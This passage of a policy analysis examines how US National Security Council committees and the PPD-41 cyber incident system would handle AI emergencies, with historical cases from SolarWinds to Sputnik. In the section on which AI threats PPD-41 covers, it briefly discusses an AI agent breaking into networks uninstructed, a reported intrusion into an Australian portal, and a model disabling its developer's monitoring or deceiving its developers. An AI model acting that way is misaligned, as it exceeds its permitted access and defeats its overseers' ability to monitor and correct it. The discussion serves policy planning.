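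After a meeting of either committee, the NSC's Executive Secretary writes a very short summary. Under NSPM-1, the summary must record what the committee concluded, what it left undecided, and which departments or lower committees must act. Recording what was left undecided matters because a department that mistakes a long discussion for a decision can do real damage in a crisis.

### Deputies, principals and President in turn

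A crisis that lasts more than a day usually needs several sessions. The deputies meet first to establish the facts and narrow the options. The President or the principals choose among those options. The deputies then meet again to check whether the departments have carried out the decision and to respond to new developments.

Some of these steps can merge. Soviet hard-liners moved against Mikhail Gorbachev on 18 August 1991. The next day, according to Martin, Gates convened the deputies to draft a strong statement condemning the coup. Bush, Scowcroft and Cheney then attended a second meeting, so the President heard from the deputies directly. The coup had failed by 21 August.

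Bush often skipped the middle level, the Principals Committee. Kimmitt told the Daalder and Destler roundtable that the committee met only once on anything except arms control, because Bush learned that his advisers were meeting down the hall without him and wanted to be there. Kanter disputed Kimmitt's account, though mainly over arms control, on which the principals regularly met in Scowcroft's office and reported to Bush afterward. Having the President in the room saves a step, but it also exposes him to half-formed arguments and may make advisers slower to contradict one another or him.

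The cycle can also begin too late to prevent anything. On 1 August 1990, Kimmitt chaired a meeting of the deputies in Gates's absence to discuss the Iraqi troops gathering near Kuwait. They agreed that an invasion was likely, though they weren't sure how far the troops would go. Iraq invaded the next day.

### Restricted groups

Officials who fear leaks often invite fewer people to meetings. Kennedy relied on a small group of advisers in the Cuban missile crisis, and Obama's aides limited attendance when they discussed Russian interference in the 2016 election. Eight men largely set American policy during the Gulf War, though sources disagree about who the eighth was. The notes to the roundtable list the CIA director, while Martin lists Gates.

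Dennis Ross, who had run policy planning at the State Department, gave the Daalder and Destler roundtable the best argument for small groups. Because nothing leaked, he said, officials could argue intensely without worrying that somebody would use their words against them. A small group is also quicker to assemble in an emergency.

The chair may leave out someone who knows something important, as Bush's aides did with the CIA on the day of the Panama coup. Secrecy also gives leaders a reason to leave out people who disagree. Ross recalled that when the State Department's European bureau resisted new ideas about German unification, its officials "got cut out". He said this was partly because the leaders wanted to keep the subject quiet. Philip Zelikow, who worked on Europe for the NSC, found it hard to identify any harm from bypassing the formal experts. His job put him in a good position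 to judge, but he was also one of the people who bypassed them.

Bush's informal system worked badly on trade. David Gompert, another NSC veteran, said that the officials working on world trade talks could not agree on an American position and had no working formal process for settling the disagreement. Trade policy also involved the Treasury, Commerce and Agriculture departments and the trade representative, who answered to their own interest groups and did not share the security team's habits. Ross described relations with the Treasury as "non-stop combat".

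As with trade, an emergency involving an American company's AI model could bring in the Commerce Department, the science adviser and perhaps the Treasury, as well as the company itself. A small group that has managed wars together might agree quickly but still lack the knowledge and authority it needs.

### How the principals vote

Trump wrote an unusually precise decision rule into NSPM-1. The Principals Committee reaches consensus only if every voting attendee either votes for the same option or formally abstains. Without consensus, the question goes to the full council, provided at least one voting attendee lodges a formal nonconcurrence (a recorded objection). The committee also polls its voters separately on whether the matter needs the President's attention. If any of them thinks it does, the question goes to the full council even when everyone agrees on the answer.

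Suppose ten voting principals are deciding whether to warn hospitals publicly that criminals have stolen a powerful AI model. Eight want to warn them and one abstains. The Attorney General opposes the warning because it would alert the suspects before the FBI could arrest them. The table shows what could happen next.

| Vote on the warning | Poll on whether Trump must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
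| 8 for, 1 abstains, 1 formally objects | Any result | The full council decides |
| 8 for, 2 abstain | All agree that he need not | The committee can issue the guidance itself |
| 8 for, 2 abstain | 1 thinks that he must | The full council decides, with the committee's recommendation before it |
| 8 for, 1 abstains, 1 votes no without formally objecting | All agree that he need not | No consensus, but no clear route to the council either |

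A split vote has the same result whether it is nine to one or one to nine. Abstentions don't prevent consensus, even if there are nine of them and only one vote in favor. The Attorney General can't block the warning, but can send the question to Trump by objecting. A colleague who wants to avoid that delay therefore has good reason to persuade the Attorney General to abstain.

This arrangement is reasonable for most purposes because it stops a majority of secretaries from suppressing a serious objection. In an emergency, the wait for Trump to take up the question may be a few minutes if he is in the building and much longer if he is asleep or in the air. NSPM-1 sets no deadline for the full council to meet after a referral.

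The rule also gives the chair a good deal of power, because only voters who are present count. A secretary the chair didn't invite can't object. The intelligence chiefs and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs have no vote, so they can't force a referral either. Rubio presumably has one vote rather than two, since the rule counts attendees and not offices. If someone else were National Security Advisor, one more person could send a question to the President.

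All this applies to the principals. The section of NSPM-1 on the Deputies Committee mentions voting attendees but sets no requirements for a decision.

### Disputing the minutes

A voting member of either committee who thinks the minutes misstate a decision has three business days to complain in writing, though the officials in charge can allow longer in an emergency. An appeal to the White House Chief of Staff can come only after the written complaint, and the memorandum seems to allow about a week for corrected minutes before the appeal.

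This deadline is long for a crisis. If the rule had existed in August 1991, a deputy who objected to the minutes of the meeting on Monday 19 August would have had until Thursday 22 August to say so, but the Soviet coup had collapsed by Wednesday. After a session that ended late on a Friday, members could object until the following Wednesday. NSPM-1 does not suspend a decision while members dispute the minutes, so a department could spend several days acting on minutes that recorded the decision incorrectly.

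In practice, an official who spots a serious mistake would phone someone rather than use the formal procedure. The procedure is more useful afterward, when investigators or members of Congress want to know who agreed to what. During the emergency, a chair could avoid most disputes by reading the decisions aloud before anyone leaves.

### A smaller staff since 2025

Rubio reorganized the NSC staff in 2025 and put more than 100 officials on administrative leave, according to CiberCuba's *Marco Rubio's assistant is promoted to the top national security position* (2026). The staff invite attendees to a session, brief the chair, write up the decisions and check that departments carry them out. A small staff can still run one meeting well, but it will probably find it harder to run three a day for a week or to write plans for unlikely dangers in advance.

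The administration's defenders think the old staff mostly got in the way of secretaries who like one another and know what the President wants. Their example is the top-down decision to end sanctions on Syria. Attorney General Pam Bondi went along with it, according to Axios, although her department had classified Syria's leader as a terrorist. In a slower system, that classification might have held up the decision for months.

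Bush's aides did their best work informally and among friends, which offers some support for an informal process. But Kanter insisted at the Daalder and Destler roundtable that Bush's process was regular and predictable, even though it departed from the written directive. Everyone knew who would handle which kind of problem, and Gates's committee examined the analysis before it reached the top. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Trump's officials have anything similar.

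Critics have evidence from two wars. The Scholar's Stage, a blog, cites Peter Pace, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and others who blamed the breakdown of the NSC process for the poor planning before the occupation of Iraq. Obama's advisers got along far better, yet the military command, the CIA and the State Department still did little to coordinate their efforts in Afghanistan. The Afghanistan example is a good reply to the claim that friendship can replace coordination, but it also complicates the critics' case, because Obama had plenty of staff.

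The Syria decision is a weak guide to emergencies because Trump already knew what he wanted, and the departments only had to carry it out. When a warning about an AI system first arrives, the President may have no view because nobody yet knows what has happened. Somebody has to find that out before there is an order to carry out.

### Rubio's two jobs

Trump first gave Secretary of State Rubio the additional post of national security adviser only "in the interim", MPR News reported in *Trump names Secretary of State Rubio as acting national security adviser* (2025). Trump made the appointment permanent on 22 September 2026, according to Martinez's *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (2026).

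People who worked with Kissinger disagree about how well the same arrangement worked in the 1970s. Gompert told the roundtable that having Kissinger hold both jobs "didn't work out". Peter Rodman, who served on the NSC staff under four Republican Presidents, thought procedures became more normal once Kissinger moved to the State Department, because the country again had a strong Secretary of State. He added that Kissinger's clashes with the Defense Secretary produced stalemates that President Gerald Ford could not resolve. The historian Michael Beschloss told Michigan Public (2025) that critics thought the double role gave Kissinger too much power and persuaded Ford to take away his White House job in 1975.

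Haass's experience supports Adams-Smith's objection that Rubio can't be an honest broker. He said of assistant secretaries who chaired meetings while representing their own departments that it was very hard to be "both a player and the referee". But a President who trusts one person with both jobs removes a traditional source of quarrels, which could save time in an emergency.

Secretaries of State travel often, but Rubio can delegate the chair, so his absence need not stop a meeting. It would help if he chose the substitute before an emergency.

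### The meeting at Camp David

Trump's principals do meet, though not always in the way NSPM-1 describes. On 2 October 2026 they met for several hours at Camp David to discuss the war with Iran and the conflict between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis in Yemen. The administration did not announce the meeting, and Axios learned of it from three officials. Vice President JD Vance chaired it, and the others present were Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the envoy Steve Witkoff, CIA director John Ratcliffe and General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Trump was talking to reporters that afternoon while they met.

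The previous such meeting had taken place in June 2025, days before Israel went to war with Iran. Both meetings support the defenders' view that a few senior people can meet discreetly and talk at length without much formal process. But most of the participants had already dealt with the region for months, and they would not have that familiarity with a sudden AI emergency.

It is not publicly known whether the October meeting was a formal session of the Principals Committee. Vance could have chaired a formal session if Rubio had delegated the job to him. If the meeting was informal, the rules on voting and minutes did not apply. One of the officials told Axios that "things were decided or at least deeply discussed". In a formal session, the Executive Secretary would have had to record whether the group made decisions or only discussed them.

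## How the cyber incident system feeds the committees

Serious computer incidents are the only kind of technology threat for which the White House has a standing procedure for bringing them to the deputies and principals. Barack Obama set out this procedure on 26 July 2016 in *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41). *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* defines a serious incident, names the agencies in charge and gives roles to two coordinating groups, one for policy and one for operations, neither of which can order a department to act.

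### What counts as a significant cyber incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, availability or integrity (freedom from tampering) of computers, the information on them or the physical systems they control. A cyber incident is *significant* if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Related incidents can qualify as a group.

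This definition does not require an attacker. Obama's opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error as dangers alongside malicious activity, so a contractor who brings down a network by accident can cause a cyber incident. An exploitable weakness, such as a flaw in common software, may also count.

Federal agencies also use a severity scale, which the Obama administration released with the directive. Coordination under PPD-41 starts at level 3.

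| Level | Name and color | Expected effect on the interests above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | None worth acting on, or the report is unconfirmed |
| 1 | Low, green | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Possible |
| 3 | High, orange | Likely and demonstrable, so the incident is "significant" |
| 4 | Severe, red | Likely and significant in scale |
| 5 | Emergency, black | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

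CISA kept all six levels of the scale in its December 2024 draft of a new national response plan. *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, still cited that draft in late November 2026.

The step from level 2 to level 3 depends on whether harm is "possible" or "likely", which officials may have to guess in the first hours. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sets a firmer rule for federal networks. Any breach that is a "major incident" under the budget office's guidance is automatically a significant cyber incident.

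### Who does what

Obama divided the response into three main jobs and gave each a lead agency. The FBI, acting for the Justice Department, leads the threat response. It collects evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response, helping victims protect and repair their systems and finding out who else is at risk. CISA now does most of that work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A victim, whether a company or a federal agency, looks after its own customers and operations.

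If hackers shut down a chain of hospitals, FBI agents would examine the servers while CISA helped restore them and warned other hospitals. Intelligence analysts would look for a foreign government's involvement. The Department of Health and Human Services would also take part because it is responsible for the health sector.

The Cyber Response Group handles policy. It brings together senior officials from the main security departments and agencies, and from the Treasury, Energy and Commerce. Commerce has a regular place here that it lacks in NSPM-1. The group follows the incident, settles disputes that the operational group cannot, and works out options. When it needs higher-level guidance, it sends recommendations to the Deputies Committee. Obama established this link under his own NSC rules "or any successor", so it should also work under Trump's.

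It is less clear who runs the group. Obama gave the chair to the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator or "an equivalent successor". Trump's first administration abolished that post in 2018, and the National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, has a different and larger job. The White House therefore has to decide which official counts as the successor, preferably before an incident.

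The Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles operations and exists only for the length of one incident. The principals, the deputies or the Cyber Response Group can order one to form, and any two agencies that normally attend the Cyber Response Group can have one formed by requesting it. One must also form if a significant incident affects a company on a Homeland Security list of operators whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The department keeps that list secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes any AI developers.

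Under these rules, two agencies can start a coordinated response without persuading the National Security Advisor, an option Richard Clarke did not have in 2001. They still can't force the deputies or principals to meet, but a reluctant advisor would find it harder to ignore a group that the FBI and CISA had already formed.

The three lead agencies normally belong to the group, and they can bring in state governments, foreign partners and private companies. The group dissolves when the incident no longer needs the special procedures, or no longer needs more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review of how the dissolved group performed, with a report due within 30 days.

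These groups still need to receive information in a form they can use. On 11 November 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described new guidance to CISA's staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. A week of national outages began the next day.

### SolarWinds: four days to organize

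The system's best-known test came in December 2020. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program made by SolarWinds that many agencies used to manage their networks. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020, and no agency recognized the campaign for about nine months.

FireEye, a private company, finally found the intrusion. On 8 December it announced that hackers had stolen some of its security tools, and its investigators traced the break-in to Orion. SolarWinds learned about the malicious code on 12 December. Reuters reported that the National Security Council met at the White House that day to discuss the hacking, but did not make clear whether cabinet secretaries, their deputies or staff attended.

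On 13 December, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. National Security Advisor Robert O'Brien cut short a trip to Europe on the 15th. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The NSC activated it, according to PubKGroup's trade summary, *White House Activates Cyber Emergency Response Under Obama-Era Directive*. The government had used such groups several times in the previous four years but had rarely acknowledged them in public.

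The government took four days to go from its first known White House meeting to a public coordination group. That is respectable, and CISA issued its most urgent order without waiting for the group. But taking two days or six would have made little difference, because the Russians had already had access for most of a year.

The group told the public on 5 January 2021 that the hackers were probably Russian. About 18,000 customers had installed the compromised updates, but the hackers had gone further into the networks of fewer than ten federal agencies. The Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April and stood the group down four days later.

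The White House has not published the 30-day review. Biden also set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and outside experts. He told it to start with SolarWinds, but the board studied a different software flaw.

### Salt Typhoon: a group that could not evict the intruders

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The group collected records of who was calling whom, listened to some calls and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The press began reporting the intrusions in late September 2024, and the administration formed a coordination group in October.

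The procedure was the same as for SolarWinds, but results came more slowly. In early December, two months after the first reports, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said the hackers had broken into at least eight American telecom companies, none of which had fully removed them. She added a ninth company at the end of the month.

Much of the difference comes from who owned the networks. In 2020 many of the most important victims were federal agencies, and CISA has legal power to order civilian agencies to disconnect a program, but it has no such power over telephone companies. In 2024 the lead agencies could share evidence and publish advice, but they couldn't make AT&T replace a router. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, attends the Cyber Response Group only if the chair invites it. In January 2025 the commission ruled that the companies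 had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

The technical job was also harder, because agencies could switch Orion off for a while, but nobody can switch off the national telephone network to clean it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the 2024 group was badly run. It suggests that a coordination group will struggle wherever private companies own the systems, as they do with nearly all of the most capable AI models.

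Nobody outside the government has been able to examine the response properly. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, before they finished.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures disrupted American offices, airports and banks. The table draws on two ABC News articles, *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers* (2026), the second of which is an Associated Press story.

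| Date | What failed | The operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November | Microsoft's email and other tools | An earlier upgrade of network capacity |
| Friday 13 November | Air traffic communications, which grounded all flights for more than four hours | Work to replace copper wire with fiber-optic cable |
| Monday 16 November | Online services at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
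| Monday 16 November | United Airlines' applications for pilots | A "technology issue" |
| Tuesday 17 November | A National Security Agency network for classified messages | Routine maintenance |
| Tuesday 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
| Tuesday 17 November | Sign-in at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |

The White House became involved because of the ground stop. A contractor for L3Harris, which owns the old network, was changing the lines at a remote site in Arkansas. Routers across the system were soon receiving more than 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and some radar feeds failed (Ma, 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures as a precaution. Service recovered once engineers found the site and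 disconnected it.

Trump heard about the FAA ground stop within 30 minutes of the order, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). FAA head Bryan Bedford said that the Situation Room and the whole national security apparatus had gone into action. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described a conference call with the FBI director, the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department, who feared a foreign cyberattack. This was far quicker than with the AI warnings earlier in the year, though a ground stop is obvious without any analysis.

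Officials have not said which body, if any, held that call. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that every cabinet member with jurisdiction or a direct connection to the problem took part in the response (Gooding, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, 2026). That could describe a meeting of the Principals Committee, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group or many separate phone calls. Officials have confirmed only the call and, afterward, a White House "tiger team" to prevent another ground stop. Its members came from the FAA, the Transportation and Defense departments and the intelligence director's office (CBS News, *White House "tiger team" formed to prevent another nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

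The government has been consistent about the cause of the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House committee on 18 November that they were separate and arose from maintenance and technical changes. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, a foreign state or another malign actor. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reported that Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, testified that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no malicious activity.

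Some of Trump's supporters did not believe the administration's claim that the outages were not coordinated. The activist Laura Loomer called them a coordinated attack but offered no evidence. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reports that Clayton conceded the timing raised fair questions. Still, the operators gave different and rather embarrassing explanations, and the FBI looked into the failures and found no intruder. The best-supported explanation is a run of unrelated faults.

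At the hearing, officials also offered a broader but weaker explanation, blaming the bad week partly on new AI capabilities and more frequent patching (the installation of security fixes). This is plausible, since AI models now find flaws quickly and operators who hurry to fix them will sometimes break something. But it does not fit the most detailed explanations well. Microsoft had enlarged its network, the FAA's contractor was replacing old wire, and Chase had a bug. Mullin nonetheless planned to ask companies to tell the government more about big patches before installing them.

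The administration mostly argued about whether the outages were an attack, although PPD-41 does not require one. The outage behind the ground stop occurred on a network, made important systems unavailable, and harmed the economy and public confidence. On a plain reading of the directive, it was a significant cyber incident even though the cause was an accident. If officials drop the procedure as soon as they rule out a foreign hacker, they may also drop it when an AI system does serious damage without a hostile person behind it.

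Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director at the end of the week, and *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of why. Two sources called the departure amicable, while two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, the new Chief of Staff, had pushed him out. Cairncross's successor, Kirsten Davies, needs Senate confirmation to hold the job permanently. A week later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems.

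### The objection that nobody is in command

Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thinks the system would fail in a very large attack. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* opens with an imagined day in 2030 when power, banks, telephones and flights all fail together. CISA would coordinate the civilian response, but Faulhaber points out that it has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government in a crisis. He wants a lead organization with more authority. He also wants a physical operations center where CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department, the military, intelligence agencies and state and local officials would work side by side, because the attack might disrupt the video links they would otherwise rely on.

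Obama specified that a coordination group does not change any agency's powers or chain of command. Departments keep control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. When several agencies' systems go down, each agency decides whether to restart its own, and the others can only send a written recommendation.

There are good reasons for this arrangement, though. The agencies do different things under different laws. An FBI agent needs a warrant to search a company's servers, and the law restricts what soldiers can do inside the United States. A presidential directive can't move those powers to CISA, and Congress might not want to. The President also commands the system, and disputes go up through the Cyber Response Group to the deputies and principals so that people who can speak for their departments can decide them.

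Faulhaber's criticism also overlooks the orders CISA can already give, such as its instruction to disconnect Orion. But CISA can't tell the FBI to delay an arrest or the Energy Department to send engineers to one state before another. Those disputes would have to go to more senior officials, which works if one of the four conveners calls a meeting promptly. In an attack that spreads within minutes, a dispute that takes three hours to reach the deputies may be over before they meet. The operations center would help with that delay and require no new legal powers, so it seems the better half of the proposal.

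The problem may be worse for AI because the administration has built a separate structure for it, a White House task force that does not include CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. If an AI system attacked a power company, CISA would lead the asset response under PPD-41, but the officials who knew most about AI would be on a task force that CISA is not part of.

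### PPD-41 after ten years

The government planned to review PPD-41 in 2026 but had not published a revised version by early December. Unless an unpublished revision exists, the response to an AI-enabled attack would follow rules that Obama issued before CISA or the National Cyber Director existed.

In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), which changed the rules for systems that handle military, intelligence and classified work, including those in civilian departments. It gives the director of the National Security Agency the kind of command power that Faulhaber finds missing elsewhere. If there is a substantial threat to these systems, the director can issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to take any lawful action to protect them. The power extends to systems that a contractor runs for the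 agency, so it would cover an AI company's servers if they were part of such a system, but not the company's ordinary business.

NSPM-12 also created a Policy Coordination Committee for these systems under an NSC staff member, so problems with them can reach the deputies by a separate route. Trump ordered new reporting standards too, with thresholds for which incidents agencies must report. He allowed 60 days for the recommendations, 60 for a committee to adopt them and 60 for agencies to update their plans. If everyone used the full time, agencies would finish around 9 December 2026. Agencies will report to the National Security Agency's director or to one of three chief information officers, and someone in that office will have to decide whether the National Security Advisor needs to know.

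Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, deals with an earlier stage. Such clearinghouses collect reports of flaws so that the people who can fix them hear in time. This matters more as AI models find flaws faster than companies can repair them. PPD-41 allows a vulnerability to count as a cyber incident, so a sufficiently dangerous flaw could in principle justify a coordination group before anyone had exploited it. But a clearinghouse cannot form such a group itself, so its staff would have to convince two agencies or the White House.

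### Which AI threats fit the definition

PPD-41 clearly covers an AI-enabled attack on hospitals or banks, whether a person or a model chose the targets. It also clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a network without being instructed to. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal was a cyber incident under PPD-41. It was probably not a significant one for the United States because it did little harm, although it strained relations with an ally.

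Stealing model weights through a network also fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, because it breaches the confidentiality of information on a computer. Whether the theft is significant depends on the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied one of the most capable models in the country, officials could reasonably expect harm to national security and rate the theft at level 3 or above before anyone had used the model. PPD-41 is therefore more useful here than California's reporting law, which generally requires a report only after someone has been hurt. It is less clear whether PPD-41 covers an employee who carries the weights out on a drive, because that theft may not involve a network.

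A model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems is even harder to classify. The definition applies if the model disables the company's monitoring software, because that damages the integrity of a computer system. It may not apply if the model only deceives its developers about what it is doing, even if the deception is more worrying.

PPD-41 does not cover dangerous capabilities as such. If the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 showed that a model could break into almost any bank, each flaw the model found might count as a cyber incident, but the model itself would not, because nothing would yet have happened to a network. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is even further outside the definition, because the harm need not involve a computer network after the user reads the answer.

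An intelligence report that China had trained a model far more capable than any American company's would not rate a 1 on the severity scale. No agency could use PPD-41 to form a coordination group over it, so the Director of National Intelligence would have to ask one of the four conveners for a meeting.

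## Technology shocks that reached the council, 1949 to 2016

PPD-41 would not cover a foreign breakthrough in AI, so officials meeting about one would have to rely mostly on precedent. Five earlier shocks left useful records: the first Soviet atomic test, Sputnik, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a wave of intrusions into military computers in 1998, and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Few led to anything like an emergency session.

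### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan five days earlier. The debris set off the 112th alert in the Air Force's detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test.

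After 111 false alarms, the Air Force had good reason to check before telling the President. It sent up more planes and alerted Britain, which ordered its own special flights. The Navy analyzed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and a private contractor called Tracerlab studied the debris. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, then convened a panel under the engineer Vannevar Bush that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel agreed that the debris was consistent with an atomic explosion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 20 days after the flight.

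CIA analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. On 20 September, more than two weeks after the flight, they repeated that date in another paper. Burr attributes this to their having little contact with scientific intelligence. Secrecy probably contributed, since almost nobody outside the Air Force's detection unit knew what it did. The Soviets, however, learned from their spies at the British embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

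The council became involved in the debate over how to respond. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) believed he had started this debate with a memo to his fellow atomic energy commissioners after Truman's announcement. He wanted the United States to develop a thermonuclear or "super" bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite hydrogen fuel. Scientists at Los Alamos had suggested the idea during the war, but Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

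The five commissioners sent Truman a joint memorandum on 9 November, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed that the bomb would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, had a better than even chance of working, and would take at least three years to develop. They also agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. They thought that as few as ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere.

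The members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two colleagues wanted Truman to announce that the United States would not develop it for now. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted him to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to develop the bomb, provided the military agreed. The scientists on the commission's General Advisory Committee (1949) also opposed the bomb, but two of the eight who took part, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have renounced it only if the Soviet Union did the same.

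Others strongly disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Defense Secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, argued against the opponents of a crash program in a long letter to Truman, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman* (McMahon).

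Truman had given an earlier atomic question to a committee of the council in July, and he now did so again. The new "special committee" consisted of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. They met as a group only twice, on 22 December 1949 and 31 January 1950, largely because Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed strongly. Acheson did much of the work through separate conversations.

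R. Gordon Arneson, one of Acheson's aides, described the debate over the hydrogen bomb in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989). Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and the chemist James Conant, who all opposed the bomb but did not persuade him. The four State Department officials who handled the question had agreed from the start that there was no real choice but to pursue it. George Kennan, the department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, opposed the bomb and was not part of the group.

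On 31 January the committee took its recommendation to Truman, who accepted it in a meeting of about seven minutes. He directed the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, according to a summary of his letter in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). He also ordered a review of national strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* and called for a huge increase in military spending. In public he said only that work on the bomb would "continue". Newspapers took this to mean that he had ordered the bomb built, and a secret order in March for an all-out effort confirmed this reading, according to The New York Review of Books.

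The commissioners' technical estimates were fairly accurate. The United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in November 1952, slightly sooner than the three-year minimum they had estimated, although the design they had in mind in 1949 did not work. The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. His account is strong evidence against Lilienthal's position, though Truman's advisers were guessing about Stalin when they rejected it.

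The 1949 Soviet atomic test is a weak guide to a Chinese breakthrough in AI. An atomic test spreads debris that a plane can collect over the open ocean. Training a model leaves no such evidence, and the developer can keep the result hidden for months. Truman could also take 130 days after announcing the Soviet test to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, because nobody could build one in less than a few years. A country that trained a model able to break into banks could use it immediately.

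### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The full council discussed it six days later, with Eisenhower in the chair and more than 30 people in the room (National Security Council, 1957). Sputnik was the first item on the agenda of a regular Thursday meeting, not an emergency session. The council also met on each of the next four Thursdays.

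On 8 October, before Thursday's council meeting, Eisenhower met Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and several others. According to the notes of his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, Quarles admitted that an Army rocket could have put up a satellite at least a year earlier. The administration had instead chosen a Navy project, Vanguard, partly to keep the satellite program separate from military missiles. Eisenhower defended that program to reporters on 9 October, so he had already committed himself in public when the council met.

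Allen Dulles, the CIA director, opened with an intelligence briefing. He said the Sputnik launch was not a surprise because the intelligence agencies had estimated a year earlier that the Soviets could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. He put its weight at 165 to 185 pounds. Eisenhower interrupted to say that a senior Soviet scientist thought somebody in America had misplaced a decimal point. Nobody pursued the point. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, which was within Dulles's range.

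The council also heard from scientists. Robert Cutler, the White House aide who ran the agenda, called on Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences. Bronk was worried that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. John Hagen, who ran the Vanguard satellite program, reported that one satellite was finished and that a three-stage test rocket had left for Florida the day before.

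The council had no options paper. The only real alternative came from Arthur Larson, the head of the US Information Agency, who said he hesitated to speak because he wasn't sure he believed what he was about to say. He argued that the damage would add up if the Russians kept winning, so the United States should plan to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not set up a vast research program and try to beat the Russians in every part of it.

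The council then "noted" Eisenhower's view that everyone should stick to the existing program. He wanted officials to tell Congress and the press that they had a good plan and would keep to it.

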